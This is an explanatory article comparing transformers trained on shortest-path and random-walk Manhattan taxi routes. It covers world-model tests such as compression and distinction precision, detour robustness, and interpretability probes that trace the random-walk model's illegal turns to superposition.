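# Random-Walk and Shortest-Path Training: Which Gives a Transformer the Better World Model?

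## How can one test whether a model trained on routes has learned the map?

In research on neural networks, a world model is a model's implicit representation of a domain's states and of which moves lead from one state to another. The idea comes up most often with transformers, the networks behind today's language models, because of how they learn. A transformer receives the beginning of a sequence and assigns a probability to every token, or item, that could come next. Training adjusts the network so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The network is given only the sequences, such as the moves of a chess game or the turns of a car journey, and not the rules that produced them.

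A network could learn to predict the next token in a chess game or a route either by accumulating surface statistics (correlations between tokens) or by building some internal equivalent of the chessboard or the street map. The difference matters when someone uses the model for a task its training sequences did not cover, such as finding a way around a closed road.

City streets make a convenient test case because researchers can compare what a model has learned with the true map. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn taxi routes through Manhattan, some shortest paths and some random walks. To test whether the models had learned the street map, they could start from two tests earlier researchers developed on board games.

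### Legal moves and probes

In the older test, from *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues trained transformers on chess games in a notation that gives each move as its starting and ending squares, such as f1b5. They then gave a model the game so far plus a starting square, such as f1, and read its next token as a prediction of where the piece on that square can go. If the piece is a bishop and the model outputs g1, it has probably failed to track the piece, since bishops do not move sideways. The researchers counted any legal move as correct, even if the player had made a different one, so that the test would measure knowledge of the board separately from knowledge of strategy.

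After training on 200,000 games, the model's top answer was legal 97.7% of the time. Toshniwal and colleagues also used a stricter measure. If a piece had five legal destinations, for example, they checked what share of the model's top five answers were legal. The average was 85.6%. They attributed the gap to the training data, since people play sensible moves and training on their games does little to teach a model to rank every legal move highly.

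The simpler of these counts became the next-token test, which measures how often a model's top prediction is a legal move. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied it to the board game Othello and added a second test using a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a model's internal activations. Their probe predicted whether each square was empty, black or white, and a probe for the taxi routes predicts which intersection the taxi has reached.

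Probes need a control, because even a network with random weights passes along some information about its input. The best Othello probe erred on under 2% of squares, against about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. This shows that the trained network's activations contain the board, but a network may contain information that it never uses. Li and colleagues therefore altered the activations until the probe's output matched a different board, and found that the predicted moves changed to suit the new board. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) later proposed criteria for a world model that also require checks that the representation is not a trivial by-product of the data or the task.

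One can also train models on the state itself. In the benchmark *Chess-World-Model* (2026), models learn to output the complete game state after every move. This is useful for comparing network designs, but it cannot show whether models would have gained the same knowledge by predicting moves alone.

### What it means to recover a map

Vafa and colleagues wanted to define success without relying on a network's internals. They treated the world as a deterministic finite automaton (DFA), which is a finite set of states with fixed rules for which tokens are allowed in each state and which state each one leads to. An illegal token leads to a reject state that no later token can leave. On a street map, the tokens are compass directions and the states are, roughly, intersections. In the taxi data, a state also includes the destination, because the token that ends a route is legal only at the destination.

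Two more terms help. A prefix is the sequence of tokens that a model has received so far, and a suffix is a possible continuation. Write $L^W(q)$ for the set of all suffixes that the true world $W$ allows from state $q$, and $L^m(s)$ for the set of suffixes that model $m$ can generate after prefix $s$, with every token along the way having a probability above zero. The model recovers the DFA if

$$L^m(s) = L^W(q) \quad \text{for every state } q \text{ and every prefix } s \text{ that leads to } q.$$

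The condition covers suffixes of every length, but Proposition 2.3 of Vafa and colleagues reduces it to single steps. A model recovers the DFA if and only if, after every valid prefix, it gives positive probability to exactly the legal next tokens. If all the suffixes match, then those of length one match. Conversely, a suffix is legal when each of its tokens is legal in turn, so a model that is right at every step is right about the whole suffix.

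The proposition holds only for perfect agreement, so it gives the next-token test limited support. The test also checks only the model's most probable token, whereas the proposition concerns the whole set of tokens the model would allow.

A model can predict legal moves almost perfectly without any information about the board, which the paper illustrates with a game called cumulative Connect-4. Players take turns dropping disks into seven columns of $n$ rows each, and they play until the board is full, even if someone gets four in a row. A move is legal if its column still has room. When $n = 1000$, a model that gives each column a probability of 1/7 at every turn predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states. Each column holds between 0 and 1,000 disks, so the share of positions with no full column is $(1000/1001)^7$, or about 99.3%, and any move is legal in those positions.

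Trained networks can show a milder form of the same fault. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) found in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* that sequence models adapted to new tasks tend to lump together different states that have the same legal next moves.

### Continuations that tell two states apart

Two different positions in cumulative Connect-4 can allow the same moves for a long time. If columns are 1,000 rows high and the first column is empty in one position but holds one disk in the other, dropping disks into that column distinguishes the positions only at the thousandth drop, which is legal only if the column started empty. A test of single moves will almost never find the difference, so a better test has to use longer sequences of moves.

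A theorem that John Myhill and Anil Nerode proved in the 1950s guarantees that such suffixes exist. Two prefixes are equivalent if the same suffixes are legal after both. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of sequences if and only if the prefixes of those sequences fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. So for any two different states of the smallest automaton, some suffix is legal from exactly one of them.

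Vafa and colleagues define the Myhill–Nerode interior of two states as the set of suffixes that are legal from both. The Myhill–Nerode boundary of an ordered pair $(q_1, q_2)$ is the set of suffixes that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, each ending at the first token that is illegal from $q_2$. Interiors can be enormous. In their example of two Connect-4 positions, the shortest suffix in the boundary has 4 moves, while the interior contains about $8.8 \times 10^{27}$ suffixes of 29 moves each.

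A model has a boundary too. Given two prefixes $s_1$ and $s_2$, it consists of the shortest suffixes that the model accepts after $s_1$ and rejects after $s_2$. Write $B_W$ for the true boundary of the two states and $B_m$ for the model's boundary. Write $D_W$ for all the suffixes, minimal or not, that are legal from $q_1$ but not from $q_2$, and $D_m$ for all those that the model accepts after $s_1$ but not after $s_2$. The paper's two scores are then:

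$$\text{boundary recall} = \frac{|B_W \cap D_m|}{|B_W|}$$

$$\text{boundary precision} = \frac{|B_m \cap D_W|}{|B_m|}$$

Recall is the share of truly distinguishing suffixes that the model also treats as distinguishing. Precision is the share of the suffixes the model treats as distinguishing that actually distinguish the two states. Neither formula depends on the size of the interior, so the easy cases don't raise a model's score.

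The distinction test measures precision and recall on pairs of different states. The compression test uses two prefixes that lead to the same state, so a good model should accept the same suffixes after both. No suffix truly separates a state from itself, so the true boundary is empty. Recall would require dividing by zero, so the test uses only precision. A model scores 0 if it accepts any suffix after one prefix but not the other, and by convention 1 if it accepts the same suffixes after both.

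Neither test is enough alone. In Connect-4, a model that guesses uniformly treats all prefixes alike, so its compression score is perfect, but its recall is 0 for every pair of different states.

Computing these scores requires a rule for which tokens a model accepts. Real networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so a cutoff of zero would count every token as accepted. Vafa and colleagues instead count a token as accepted if its probability is above a threshold, ε, which they set to 0.01 for their main results. A high threshold can make a model appear to reject streets to which it only gives a low probability, and a very low one can make it appear to accept streets that do not exist.

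### A toy map

A map with five intersections, leaving destinations out, is enough to show the scores at work.

| Intersection | Legal moves |
|---|---|
| P | E, to R |
| Q | E, to T |
| R | N, to X; S, to X |
| T | N, to X |
| X | none; routes stop here |

The legal suffixes are E, EN and ES from P, but only E and EN from Q. The boundary of (P, Q) is therefore {ES}. The boundary of (Q, P) is empty, because every suffix that is legal from Q is also legal from P.

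Suppose a model gives E nearly all the probability at both P and Q, and after that step gives N a probability of 0.7 and S a probability of 0.3 in both cases. Comparing single steps at P and Q reveals no error, because the model accepts only E at each. The next-token test also reveals no error, because the model's most probable tokens, E and then N on both routes, are all legal. But the model accepts ES after both P and Q, so it misses the only suffix that distinguishes them, and its recall is 0 out of 1.

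Precision detects a different mistake. A model could be right about P but wrongly reject E at Q. It would then accept ES after P but not after Q, which gives it a recall of 1, even though it rejects ES after Q for the wrong reason. The shortest suffix it accepts after P but not after Q is E, which is legal from both, so its precision is 0.

To test compression, suppose two routes, A and B, both end at P. The model gives S a probability of 0.3 after A followed by E, but only 0.005 after B followed by E, which is below the threshold of 0.01. It therefore accepts ES after A but not after B. The model's boundary is {ES} and the true boundary is empty, so its compression precision is 0, even though its most probable move may be legal every time.

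In the same example, the result depends on the threshold and the order of the routes. At a threshold of 0.001, the model accepts S after both routes and passes. At 0.5, it rejects S after both and still passes, even though it is now rejecting a real street. The test compares only suffixes that the model accepts after the first route and rejects after the second, so if B came first, the model would pass at all three thresholds.

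### Estimating the scores

On a real map, a model's whole boundary is too large to list because the number of suffixes grows exponentially with their length, so Vafa and colleagues estimate it by sampling. For the compression test, they pick a state at random, choose a length, and take two random walks of that length backwards from the state to get two different prefixes that end there. The model then generates 30 complete continuations of the first prefix, using only tokens with probability above ε, and they look up the probabilities of the same tokens after the second prefix. The pair fails if any of those probabilities is not above ε. The score is an upper bound because 30 samples can miss a violation but cannot produce a false one.

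The test is still severe. Thirty continuations of 40 tokens contain 1,200 tokens, so if each token had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, a pair would pass only about 30% of the time.

The distinction test takes two different states and a prefix leading to each. It computes the true boundary from all continuations of length five; longer ones reportedly make little difference. Recall measures how many of the suffixes in that boundary the model accepts after the first prefix and rejects after the second. To measure precision, the test again samples 30 continuations from the model, trims each one that separates the prefixes to its shortest distinguishing part, and checks those parts against the map.

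These tests require only the model's output probabilities. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) applies the same two ideas inside the network. It measures how much the sets of active neurons overlap when two inputs lead to the same state and when they lead to different states.

*World Modeling in Transformers* (Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas, 2026) identifies a limitation of the compression test that comes from relying on outputs. A failed pair shows that the model treated two equivalent prefixes differently somewhere along a continuation, but not where the error began. The model may have misrepresented its position at the end of a prefix, or it may have represented that position correctly and made an error many moves later.

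## How much better did the random-walk model do, and is the comparison fair?

Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and dropoff points of taxi rides within Manhattan from public records for early 2014, matched each point to the nearest intersection, and generated their own turn-by-turn routes between them. Their street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets, each leading from one intersection to another in one of eight compass directions. A typical intersection has two exits. A state consists of the taxi's current intersection and its destination, so the true automaton has about 21 million states ($4580^2$, plus one for finished routes).

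Every training sequence gives the origin, the destination, the turns, and a token that ends the route. For the shortest-path set, the researchers used Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest paths. For the noisy-shortest-path set, they imitated traffic by adding a random amount to each street's length, equal on average to the length itself. They did this 50 times and computed the shortest paths each time, so the same trip could have several routes.

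The random-walk set does not use the taxi trips. Each walk starts at a random intersection, takes a random exit at every step, and stops after a random number of steps between 3 and 100, and the place where it stops becomes the destination. Such walks often double back, so the origin and destination are usually close together. Beckmann and colleagues measured a median distance of nine moves between them.

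Vafa and colleagues trained transformers of two sizes on each set, based on the language model GPT-2, and reported results for whichever size predicted held-out routes better. No origin–destination pair in the test data appeared in training.

### The scores

On ordinary trips all three models do well. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they generate are valid, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes are the true shortest path. The standard tests barely separate the models either, whereas the compression and distinction tests produce large gaps:

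| Model | Next-token test | Probe for current intersection | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained transformer | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest-path | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy-shortest-path | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random-walk | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

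The random-walk model distinguishes different states almost perfectly but fails the compression test for half of the states. Its errors appear only over longer continuations, and it scored 100% when Vafa and colleagues limited the test to a single next token. Beckmann and colleagues later ran the original code on the released models and got compression scores of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.52, nearly the same as the original results.

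### Detours

The detour test checks whether the differences matter when the models generate routes. As a model generates a route, the researchers replace some of its moves with other legal ones. They choose each replacement either at random or "adversarially", which means picking the legal move to which the model assigns the lowest probability. They make sure the taxi can still reach its destination within 100 moves. The table gives the share of routes that were still valid.

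| Model and type of detour | 0% of moves replaced | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest-path, random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy-shortest-path, random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random-walk, random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Shortest-path, adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy-shortest-path, adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
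| Random-walk, adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

A rough calculation suggests that a single detour was usually enough to ruin a route generated by the shortest-path model. Routes in its training set average about 38 moves, so replacing 1% of moves would put at least one detour in about a third of routes that long. The share of valid routes fell by about the same amount.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. The paper says the origin–destination pairs came from "the test set", but each of the three route sets has its own test set. If each model was tested on pairs from its own set, the random-walk model had much shorter trips to complete.

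### Reconstructed maps

In another experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave all three models randomly chosen origins and destinations. Here the random-walk model's lead was much smaller. About 20% of its routes were invalid, compared with 25% for the shortest-path model and 35% for the noisy-shortest-path model. However, its routes were less direct and contained about 1.6 times as many moves in total as the shortest-path model's, so it failed about half as often per move.

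The researchers then tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. Their algorithm keeps the true intersections in place and adds real streets for as long as a route follows them. When a route makes an illegal move, the algorithm adds a made-up street to a nearby intersection, choosing the one from which the rest of the route can follow real streets the longest. It allows only one street per direction at each intersection and limits the length of each street.

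The map for the random-walk model contained streets labelled northwest that ran east, and streets that would have to pass over others. To check whether a few random errors could produce such a map, the researchers took valid routes and randomly changed one move in as many of them as the model had got wrong. The resulting map was much closer to the real one. This control rules out scattered random errors as the explanation, but not errors that cluster in particular situations, which could occur if a model had the right map but sometimes misidentified its position on it. Beckmann and colleagues later argued for that explanation.

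The maps of the other two models were also incoherent, and the method does not clearly rank the three. Under the main settings, the algorithm could not fit 1,987 of the random-walk model's 6,400 routes onto any map, compared with 1,513 for the shortest-path model and 2,213 for the noisy-shortest-path model. Longer routes are harder to fit, which puts the random-walk model at a disadvantage.

### How much depends on the acceptance rule?

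Vafa and colleagues repeated the compression and distinction tests with thresholds (ε) other than 0.01 and with two other rules for accepting tokens. Under a top-k rule, a model accepts its k most probable tokens. Under a top-p rule, it accepts the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. In the table, S, N and R stand for the shortest-path, noisy-shortest-path and random-walk models. These runs used smaller samples, with standard errors of up to 0.08, so the row for ε = 0.01 differs slightly from the main results.

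| Acceptance rule | Compression: S | N | R | Distinction recall: S | N | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| ε = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 1.00 |
| ε = 0.0001 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.79 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| ε = 0.000001 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Top 1 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Top 2 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.73 |
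| Top 4 | 0.49 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.03 | 0.54 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Top-p, p = 0.999 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.31 | 1.00 |

The random-walk model mostly keeps its lead in distinction. Its distinction precision is at least 0.69 under every rule, while the other two models never exceed 0.48. Its recall is also the highest in every row except at ε = 0.000001, where it falls to 0.11. At that threshold the model probably accepts so many nonexistent streets that it hardly distinguishes one state from another.

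Its compression score of 0.99 at the same threshold is therefore no more impressive than the uniform guesser's perfect score in Connect-4. Beckmann and colleagues saw a similar effect very early in training, when a random-walk model scored 0.40 on compression even though fewer than 2% of its routes stayed on real streets.

The random-walk model's lead in compression is less robust. It is within the margin of error at ε = 0.1 and p = 0.9, and under the top-2 rule the random-walk and shortest-path models tie at 0.21. The top-2 rule suits random walks badly because a random-walk model should give all three exits at a three-exit intersection similar probabilities, so tiny differences between two prefixes can change which two it accepts. The tie is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally good, but it shows that the size of the compression gap depends on which rule the experimenters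 choose.

### Is the type of route the cause?

The three models differ in more than the type of route they learned from:

| | Shortest-path | Noisy-shortest-path | Random-walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 89.3 million | 1.5 billion | 1.5 billion |
| Routes in the training set | 2.9 million | 31 million | 91 million |
| Tokens in the training set | 120 million | 1.7 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Passes through the data (epochs) | until overfitting | 5 | 1 |
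| Total tokens processed | not reported | 8.4 billion | 4.7 billion |
| Endpoints | taxi trips | taxi trips | random start, end of walk |

The noisy-shortest-path model partly controls for model size and amount of training. It has as many parameters as the random-walk model and processed almost twice as many tokens, yet it scores about as low as the much smaller shortest-path model. So a large network and a long training run are not enough for good scores.

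Later work shows that a large network is not necessary either. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained new models on the random-walk set for six epochs, because performance had not levelled off after one. Their ordinary transformer scored 0.65 on compression and completed 85% of routes when random detours replaced 75% of its moves. Using the original test code, Beckmann and colleagues measured a compression score of 0.52 for this model, and it completed 77.5% of routes under adversarial detours.

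That network has 48 layers but is only 384 units wide, whereas the shortest-path model has 12 layers and is 768 units wide. A layer of this design has about 12 times the square of its width in parameters, so the two networks are almost exactly the same size, leaving aside the parameters that encode the tokens:

$$48 \times 12 \times 384^2 = 12 \times 12 \times 768^2 \approx 85 \text{ million}$$

The amount of data is harder to dismiss. Beckmann and colleagues trained another copy of the narrow network on random walks and tested it along the way. Each training step used about 65,500 tokens, which makes it possible to estimate how much data the network had processed at each point:

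| Random-walk tokens processed | Routes completed under 75% adversarial detours | Compression precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 4% | 0.00 |
| 0.7 billion | 29% | 0.08 |
| 2.9 billion | 60% | 0.33 |
| 20 billion | 77% | 0.48 |

The random-walk training set in the first row is close in size to the entire shortest-path set. With that little data, even random walks produced a model that failed both tests, so we can learn little about the effect of route type alone from the original comparison between the shortest-path and random-walk models.

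The noisy-shortest-path model gives a better comparison. After 8.4 billion tokens, it completed 0.2% of routes in the same detour test. The narrow network reached 29% after less than a tenth as many tokens of random walks, so the amount of data cannot explain the lead under detours, though the two networks also differ in shape and training settings. The lead in compression took longer to appear. At 0.7 billion tokens, the random-walk network scored 0.08, hardly better than the noisy-shortest-path model's 0.05.

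The training sets still differ in their endpoints, because taxi trips follow demand, whereas random walks start at every intersection equally often. The shortest-path set omits any street that lies on no shortest path between the recorded taxi endpoints, yet the compression and distinction tests sample intersections uniformly from the whole map. Random walks between the taxi endpoints would separate the effect of wandering from the effect of covering more of the city, but none of these experiments includes them.

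### Do the tests favour random walks?

Vafa and colleagues draw their test prefixes from backward random walks, so the prefixes resemble the random-walk model's training data. The shortest-path training data contains almost nothing like them, so the shortest-path model's low scores could partly reflect unfamiliar input.

How serious this is depends on whether the test filtered out improbable prefixes, which the paper leaves unclear. According to the main text, a prefix is included only if the model gives every token in it a probability above ε, but the appendix describes the random sampling without mentioning this filter. If the code applies it, the shortest-path models were tested only on prefixes to which they gave reasonably high probability, and unfamiliar input is a weaker explanation for their failures. However, few long random walks would pass such a filter, so the three models would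 have been tested on rather different prefixes. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the original code on the random-walk model, 2,500 attempts yielded 1,936 scored pairs. Some step evidently discards pairs, which is consistent with such a filter.

In the map experiment, the random-walk model also has to handle distances that were rare in its training. Its training trips have a median distance of nine moves, while the randomly chosen trips in the experiment have a median of 32.

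More fundamentally, the definition of a recovered map favors the random-walk model because it requires a model to accept every legal turn. Random walks take every legal turn equally often, so a model trained on them learns to accept them all. In the shortest-path set, the origin and destination determine the whole route, so a perfect predictor would give one turn nearly all the probability and reject the other legal turns.

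Suppose a navigator knows every street in Manhattan but names only the best next turn. If every intersection has two exits, there are 32 legal ways to make five moves, and the navigator accepts only one. Its distinction recall would be low because it rejects most of the suffixes that truly distinguish two states. Its distinction precision would also be reduced because it treats legal but wasteful turns as illegal. Vafa and colleagues did not test this inference from the definitions, but it means that low distinction scores alone cannot show that a shortest-path model doesn't know the streets.

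The argument does not extend to compression. The shortest way from an intersection to a destination is the same however the taxi got there, so the navigator would accept the same continuation after both prefixes and pass the test. The shortest-path model passed only 10% of the time. A preference for efficient routes does not explain those failures, though unfamiliar prefixes might explain some of them.

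Such a preference also can't explain illegal moves. The detour test accepts any valid route, even an inefficient one. The navigator would find the best legal way from its new position if forced off its route, but the two shortest-path models completed fewer than one route in ten when detours replaced 10% of their moves. Some of those failures could be routes that ended in the wrong place, but Beckmann and colleagues also counted illegal moves directly, on randomly chosen trips without detours. They found at least one illegal move on 28% of the shortest-path model's routes and 25% of the noisy-shortest-path model's, compared with 8.5% of the random-walk model's.

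Lack of practice may still explain why the shortest-path models do poorly after detours. A detour puts the taxi on a kind of route that is missing from their training data, while random walks include many wrong turns and recoveries. The detour results show that whatever the shortest-path models learned about the streets is of little use once the taxi leaves an efficient route. They do not show how many wrong turns the training data would need to fix this, or whether mixing a small share of random walks into the shortest paths would be enough.

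## Do the models' internals show the same difference?

The tests described so far mostly measure a model's output, so they cannot distinguish a model with a bad map from one that has a good map but loses track of its position. Beckmann and colleagues therefore examined the activations of the same three taxi models. They found a far clearer street map in the random-walk model than in the other two, and they argue that this model makes illegal turns because it loses track of its position.

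### Finding the taxi's position

A transformer processes each token in a series of layers, and each layer produces a vector of activations (1,600 numbers in the random-walk model). To find out how a model represents an intersection, the researchers averaged these vectors over many moments when a taxi was there, then subtracted the average over all moments. They call the result the intersection's feature. To read the taxi's position on a new route, they found the intersection whose average was closest to the current activations.

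In the random-walk model, this method found the right intersection 99.7% of the time, slightly more often than a trained linear probe (98.1%). The features also reflect the city's geography. A linear formula fitted to 80% of the intersections predicted the latitude and longitude of the rest almost exactly.

A "teleportation" test checks whether the model uses these features. Suppose a taxi can reach its destination by going north from intersection X or east from intersection T. The researchers give the model a route that ends at X, then subtract the feature for X from its activations and add the feature for T. If the model uses the features to locate the taxi, its top prediction should change from north to east. Across 200 such cases, the edit worked 93% of the time, compared with 8% for the features of random intersections and 0% with no edit.

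### Finding the streets and the direction of travel

A map also has to connect the intersections, so Beckmann and colleagues trained a street probe made up of eight linear probes, one for each compass direction. Each takes the model's activations partway through a route and predicts the feature of the intersection that a move in that direction would reach. They left a quarter of the starting intersections out of training so that the probes could not simply memorize the streets. For the random-walk model, the probes were right 89.2% of the time on streets leading out of those intersections, including streets the taxi did not take.

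In a second street test, the researchers added an intersection's feature to the activations, gave the model a move, and checked which feature grew most. It was the correct next intersection's feature for 76.6% of streets. But as another random-walk model trained, its score on this test fell even though its navigation improved. The researchers therefore preferred the probe, which is reasonable, but they made that choice after seeing the results.

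The models also have what the researchers call a goal compass, a plane in activation space where the angle corresponds to the direction of the destination. The researchers sorted moments in the routes into 16 groups by that direction and derived the plane from each group's average activations. When they set the angle by hand, the random-walk model's taxi followed it with a median error of 18°. When they removed the plane, over 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of routes reaching a destination 18 to 32 moves away fell from 94% to 23%.

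### The three models compared

| Measurement | Shortest-path | Noisy-shortest-path | Random-walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intersections identified at least 90% of the time | 12.7% | 17.1% | 99.6% |
| Intersections where teleportation works in most scenes | 14.9% | 16.9% | 94.0% |
| Street probe accuracy | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections whose feature gives the exact set of legal moves | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
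| Error when steering by the compass (chance: 90°) | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |
| Compression precision, original code | 0.101 | 0.054 | 0.524 |

All three models have a usable compass, but only the random-walk model does well on the map measurements.

The first row avoids one weakness of the 2024 tests because the researchers computed and tested each model's features on its own kind of route, so unfamiliar routes cannot explain the gap. The comparison of legal moves is less fair. It counts a move as legal only if the model gives it a probability above 3%, which again penalizes the shortest-path models for avoiding wasteful turns. The teleportation scenes are trips of only two moves, which may also be less familiar to models trained on taxi trips.

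The amount of training matters here too. Beckmann and colleagues took the same measurements on the narrow random-walk network during training. After about 0.1 billion tokens, roughly the size of the shortest-path training set, they could reliably identify only 8.8% of its intersections, and the street probe scored 20.5%. Both figures are close to those of the finished shortest-path model.

After 0.7 billion tokens, the figures had risen to 71.1% and 59.4%. Both were far above those of the noisy-shortest-path model, even though that model had processed over ten times as many tokens. A lack of training data therefore cannot explain its weak map.

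### Two conflicting readings of the shortest-path model

The shortest-path model's low scores conflict with an earlier result. The linear probe that Vafa and colleagues trained in 2024 read this model's position correctly 91% of the time, while the method based on averages does so about 19% of the time.

Beckmann and colleagues explain part of the difference in an appendix to the 2026 paper. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained probe reached 92.3% and the averages only 53.9%. The activations therefore contain the position, but the averages miss much of it. A likely reason is that other information in the activations varies a lot, and a probe, unlike a simple average, can learn to ignore it. Rescaling the activations to even out this variation raised the averages' score to 69.6%, which fits that explanation. But the researchers do not say why the averages scored 53.9%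 here and 19% in the main comparison.

The probe was better than the averages for reading the position but worse for changing it. Teleportation worked in 20.5% of scenes with the probe's directions, compared with 35.5% with the averages. The probe may have found information about the position that the model hardly uses.

The researchers also trained probes to read the taxi's current position and tested them at intersections left out of the training. Accuracy was above 99% for the random-walk model, 50.3% for the shortest-path model and 33.2% for the noisy-shortest-path model. The low accuracy of the last two also makes the low street scores harder to interpret, because a probe that often gets the taxi's position wrong could fail to predict the next intersection even if the model's map includes the street.

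The random-walk model represents positions more consistently and uses them more. The shortest-path model contains less information about position, but the difference is smaller than the figures of 12.7% and 99.6% suggest.

### Why a model with a map makes illegal turns

The random-walk model has only 1,600 dimensions in which to represent 4,516 intersection features. About 90% of the variation among these features fits into 244 of those dimensions, so many features overlap. When the feature for the taxi's true position is active, similar features become partly active too. This overlap, called superposition, does little harm as long as the true position has a strong signal.

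The signal weakens when the destination is far away or the route is unusual, and interference from other features grows as the route gets longer. The worst cases are moments when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and still has at least 20 to go. These make up 0.1% of moments in ordinary random walks. In the long trips used to reconstruct the map, they make up 5.4% of moments but account for 57.4% of illegal moves. The 2024 control for scattered random errors could not rule out this kind of clustering.

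The researchers sorted the illegal moves by what had gone wrong just before each one:

- In 25%, the feature of a similar intersection had become stronger than the true one.
- In 24%, the true feature was still the strongest, but others made an illegal move more likely.
- In 29%, the position signal had largely broken down, and an unrelated intersection was the strongest.
- In 16%, a feature that makes the model end the route was active, along with heavy interference.

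In most of the remaining cases, the model by chance produced a move to which it had given a tiny probability. To test the explanation, the researchers removed the interference while keeping the true position signal. This cut the total probability of illegal moves by 63% to 90%, depending on the category. Conversely, weakening the signal and adding interference when the model had the right position produced illegal moves.

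Illegal moves account for fewer than half of the failed trips. The model reached its destination on 81% of the long trips and made an illegal move on 8.5%. On the rest, roughly a tenth of all long trips, it stayed on real streets but stopped in the wrong place or ran out of moves.

Wandering makes this more likely. On trips of 10 to 25 moves, the random-walk model's successful routes averaged 3.72 times the shortest length. These detours are a habit learned from random walks and don't imply a bad map. Adjusting a single direction in the activations reduced the average to 1.26 times the shortest length, while the share of routes that ended at the destination fell only from 94.7% to 88.6%.

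### When similar intersections share a representation

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa and colleagues treated a model's grouping of states by their legal next moves as a sign of an incomplete world model. For evidence, they fine-tuned models, including some trained on Othello, on small sets of random yes-or-no labels and compared the models' answers for different boards.

The random-walk taxi model has a similar tendency. For 91% of intersections, the feature is closer to the average for intersections with the same legal moves than to any other group's average. This figure is somewhat inflated because the average for an intersection's own group includes the feature being tested. For 61% of intersections, the most similar feature belongs to another intersection with the same legal moves.

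Beckmann and colleagues reply that such grouping limits the damage from position errors. If the model confuses two intersections that have the same exits, its next move will still be legal, and it can use its record of recent positions to recover. When the model recovered from an error, the mistaken intersection typically had the same legal moves as the true one.

Grouping is also weaker in the two shortest-path models, at about 41%, so it is not a sign of a poor map. But its benefit is plausible and unproven, because nobody has trained a comparable model without it. The two papers can both be right, since a grouping that keeps a taxi on real streets may make it harder to adapt the model to a task that depends on telling the grouped intersections apart.

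### What does a failed compression test mean?

Vafa and colleagues interpreted compression failures as a sign that the model doesn't recognize when two routes lead to the same state. Beckmann and colleagues checked this on 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. For every pair, they could read the correct shared intersection from the model's activations at the end of both routes, even though the model went on to fail the test on 94 of the pairs.

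They then took two 12-move routes to each of 60 intersections and changed only the destination:

| Moves to the destination | Median length of continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 | 0.06 | 0.983 |
| 5–11 | 43 | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 | 4.45 | 0.400 |
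| 61–99 | 85 | 9.18 | 0.167 |

The two routes did not change from row to row, and the researchers could read the right intersection after both in 99.8% of cases. The score therefore depends heavily on what comes after the routes. A longer continuation gives the model more chances to fail, but length cannot fully explain the scores, because in the last three rows the score falls from 0.700 to 0.167 while the length hardly changes.

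Finally, the researchers strengthened the position signal by adding the correct intersection's feature after every move. The compression score rose from 0.524 to 0.691. The share of long trips without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success under adversarial detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. A weak position signal is therefore one cause of the failures. But about two-thirds of the compression failures remained, either because the edit was too crude to repair the signal fully or because the failures also have another cause.

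These results undermine the claim that the random-walk model has an incoherent map, but the compression test still detects a fault. If the model treated two routes to the same state as fully equivalent, it would pass the test, because it would behave identically after both, even when it made mistakes. A failed pair shows that the earlier route still affects what the model does.

That fits how the model tracks the taxi. The model relies on its representations of past positions, and when the researchers removed these, their accuracy in reading the current intersection fell from 99.8% to 14.8%.

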